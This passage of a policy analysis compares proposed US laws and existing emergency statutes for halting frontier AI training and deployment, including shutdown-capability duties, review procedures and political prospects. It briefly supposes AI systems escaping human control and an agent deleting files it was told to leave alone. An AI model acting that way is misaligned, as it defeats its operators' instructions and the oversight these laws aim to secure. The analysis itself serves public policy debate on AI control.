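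Section 8 would also restrict the President. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes Section 8 as the only way any federal actor could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A President who used IEEPA for that purpose would be acting against the expressed will of Congress, which is when Justice Jackson thought presidential power was weakest. But officials could still try to use another law by giving a different reason, such as espionage.

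A company that defied an order would face civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

### A quick trip to court, or a ban

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint rather than a bill from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let senior officials immediately halt AI development, internal use or release. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. If they did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request on an expedited schedule, but would end after a fixed period if the court had not ruled. The government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

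If officials halted the example developer on a Monday morning and did not go to court by Thursday morning, its engineers could restart the run. Under either House bill, the company itself would have to challenge the order. ARI would also require developers to state in their published safety plans when they would stop training or using a model. This could settle some disputes before an emergency, although a company might write vague conditions.

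Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules for reviewing models. It is not standby legislation, because the pause would not wait for an official to find a danger. The bill would also ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune those systems, or deploy ones they had not yet released.

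This would deal with a President who had the power to halt AI development but did not want to use it. The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued its rules, so an administration that opposed the law could prolong the pause by failing to hire people.

### Prospects after the midterms

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, wanted the House to pass it before this Congress ended on 3 January. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists that bill as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counted 11 cosponsors from both parties. Sanders's bill was also in committee, but Gioino reported that Sanders planned to reintroduce it in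 January. The other sponsors will also have to reintroduce any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January.

State law is a major obstacle to the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers related to outside audits, incident reporting or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. Lieu opposes treating federal standards as a ceiling. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep stricter state laws, but Broadband Breakfast noted a week later that she had not released a revised bill. It was also unclear whether Obernolte would support the change.

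The midterms made hearings and committee votes more likely but did not give Democrats enough votes to overcome a veto. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a Trump veto. They would normally need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill.

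AP found no clear consensus on which ideas should go into a final law. One policy analyst suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March framework, which covers children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education. A compromise limited to those subjects could pass without any power to halt AI development. Congress is more likely to require audits and incident reports first, because Republicans and Democrats have both supported them and neither measure lets officials close a business.

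### The Kill Switch Act and the emergency statutes

| | IEEPA | Section 706 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A declared emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat | For radio and certain devices, a proclaimed emergency; for wire facilities, a proclaimed state or threat of war | A finding that a listed incident has occurred |
| Foreign nexus | Required for both the threat and the property | Not required | Not required |
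| Reach over training | Foreign-owned chips and some foreign staff | Outside connections and links between sites | Not named; an order to stop inference might interrupt later stages |
| Required shutdown capability | None | None | Yes, for covered companies |
| Review | An ordinary lawsuit, with deference on the emergency | An ordinary lawsuit, with deference on whether action is necessary | Reconsideration by the Secretary, then the D.C. Circuit |
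| Compensation | No clause for a ban or freeze | For use or control of a facility, but not clearly for closure | No clause |

The Kill Switch Act would remove the foreign nexus requirement, which is IEEPA's main weakness. But it would do little about training, where the gap is widest, even though it is the bill most closely associated with the gap argument. Its clearest addition is a technical duty that neither emergency statute contains. The FRONTIER Act would fill the training gap much better, but its section 8 neither requires companies to build a shutdown system nor provides compensation for a halt.

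### If IEEPA were enough

To test whether the gaps are the main reason for a new law, suppose the Supreme Court removed them by holding that IEEPA let the President stop any American training run, even one with no foreign interest in the chips. Congress would still have several reasons to legislate.

A legal power to order a shutdown does not give a company the technical ability to obey, and the Kill Switch Act's supporters often mean this missing ability when they speak of a gap. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that no law guarantees that companies "can actually shut a system down" when it escapes human control. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours in June, so a large developer can already switch off an ordinary hosted service. Stopping thousands of agents spread across many machines may be much harder, particularly if hospitals or power companies depend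 on the same model.

Under the bill, the department must also consider requiring more gradual measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. These would reduce the harm done if officials acted on incomplete evidence and were wrong. If companies could reliably restrict particular users or abilities, which Anthropic could not do in June, officials would have less need for a complete halt. But a shutdown system works only on machines the company controls, so it would not stop someone from running stolen weights elsewhere.

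Getting evidence would also remain a problem. IEEPA requires the President to explain an emergency to Congress, but it does not require developers to tell him about dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would create a duty to report serious incidents. It would also require the largest developers to hire licensed outside auditors, who must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Without such reports, a President might use his new power too late or against the wrong company.

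The case for fair procedure and limits on abuse would be stronger if IEEPA covered every training run, because a President could then renew a halt each year, rely on secret evidence and choose which company to stop. AI developers could also face the kind of delay that KindHearts suffered, so Congress would have more reason to require deadlines, disclosure and a prompt hearing.

This is consistent with a 2024 survey by the Institute for Law & AI, which searched existing statutes for powers that could support AI oversight. The powers it found were partial and served different purposes, and none gave the President a clear general power to stop an American training run.

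The institute's 2026 commentary focuses more on how the government acts. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that the June order relied on ad hoc and potentially legally questionable authority and gave Anthropic no due process. He also criticises the government for being caught by surprise. He therefore considers federal legislation urgent, even if the June order was justified.

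Bullock was discussing the Great American AI Act, a draft from which the FRONTIER Act developed. He called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed for frontier AI, but opposed passing it unchanged because it would override too many state laws. The provisions on catastrophic risk that he lists as important include audits, transparency and funding for a federal testing centre, but not a halt power. He argues that the government cannot build technical expertise in days or even months, so it must start before a crisis. That reason for legislating early does not depend on what IEEPA allows.

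The gaps are the main reason to give officials power over training and internal use, but not the main reason to pass an AI safety law. Even if developers had perfect shutdown systems and shared all their evidence, an official would still lack a clear way to stop an unwilling American company from training on its own chips. But if Congress supplied only that power, officials might not know when to use it, and companies would have little protection if officials used it mistakenly.

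### Export controls and the Defense Production Act

Some of the gap may not need new legislation. The June order showed that export controls can take a model offline within hours, and a similar letter could keep foreign staff away from weights. A President who only wanted to protect weights or stop a public service might therefore decide he had enough power, despite doubts about whether using a hosted model is an export.

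The Defense Production Act of 1950 looks more promising for domestic work. It lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and make companies give priority to defence contracts. Its definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, and these powers require neither a foreign threat nor a declared emergency. If the military urgently needed computing power to defend electricity networks, the President might direct the developer's clusters to that work, and the training run would stop because its chips were in use.

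An order to leave the chips idle would be much harder to justify. It would not allocate them to national defence, unless the government argued that preventing a dangerous model was a defence use. The wartime closure of gold mines offers some support, but its purpose was to free miners for other work. The Act also restricts using its allocation power to control the general civilian market. In the tariff case, the Supreme Court refused to read a power to tax imports into IEEPA's words "regulate" and "importation". A court would probably also want clearer wording before accepting that a law for increasing defence production lets the President forbid production.

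The Act is more useful for gathering information, and another President could revive the reporting duty that Biden imposed under it in 2023. The reports would help officials decide when a halt was necessary but would not give them the power to order one. Congress must also periodically renew most of the Act, so it is a less dependable basis for a permanent system than a law written for AI.

### The gap as a safeguard

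Civil libertarians can argue that these gaps are valuable because a President who lacks authority over a training run must persuade the company, convince Congress or present his case to a court. Jackson's warning that emergency powers may encourage emergencies applies to a new AI law as well as to existing emergency statutes.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because officials who lack a suitable power may use an unsuitable one, as Commerce arguably did with its letter to Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act's written reasons, hearing and expiry dates would have protected the company better. The bill would also bar officials from using other statutes when they rely on an imminent catastrophic risk. The Kill Switch Act has no such clause, so it would add a new power to the existing ones.

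The Kill Switch Act's definition of loss of control also leaves considerable room for misuse. It covers a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, and it does not always require serious harm. An AI agent that deleted files after being told to leave them alone might qualify. Large companies run millions of tasks, so an official who disliked a developer could probably find such an incident. An order under the Act would have to be proportionate, and the D.C. Circuit would review it, but that court has already accepted a broad reading of "manipulate" in the Pentagon's case against Anthropic.

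The FRONTIER Act requires a much more serious danger, but delays judicial review. Adding ARI's 72-hour rule to the Act's power over training would reduce the opportunity for abuse without delaying the first order. However, if the danger was real but hard to prove, a judge could reject the government's forecast after a few days, and the developer could resume training.
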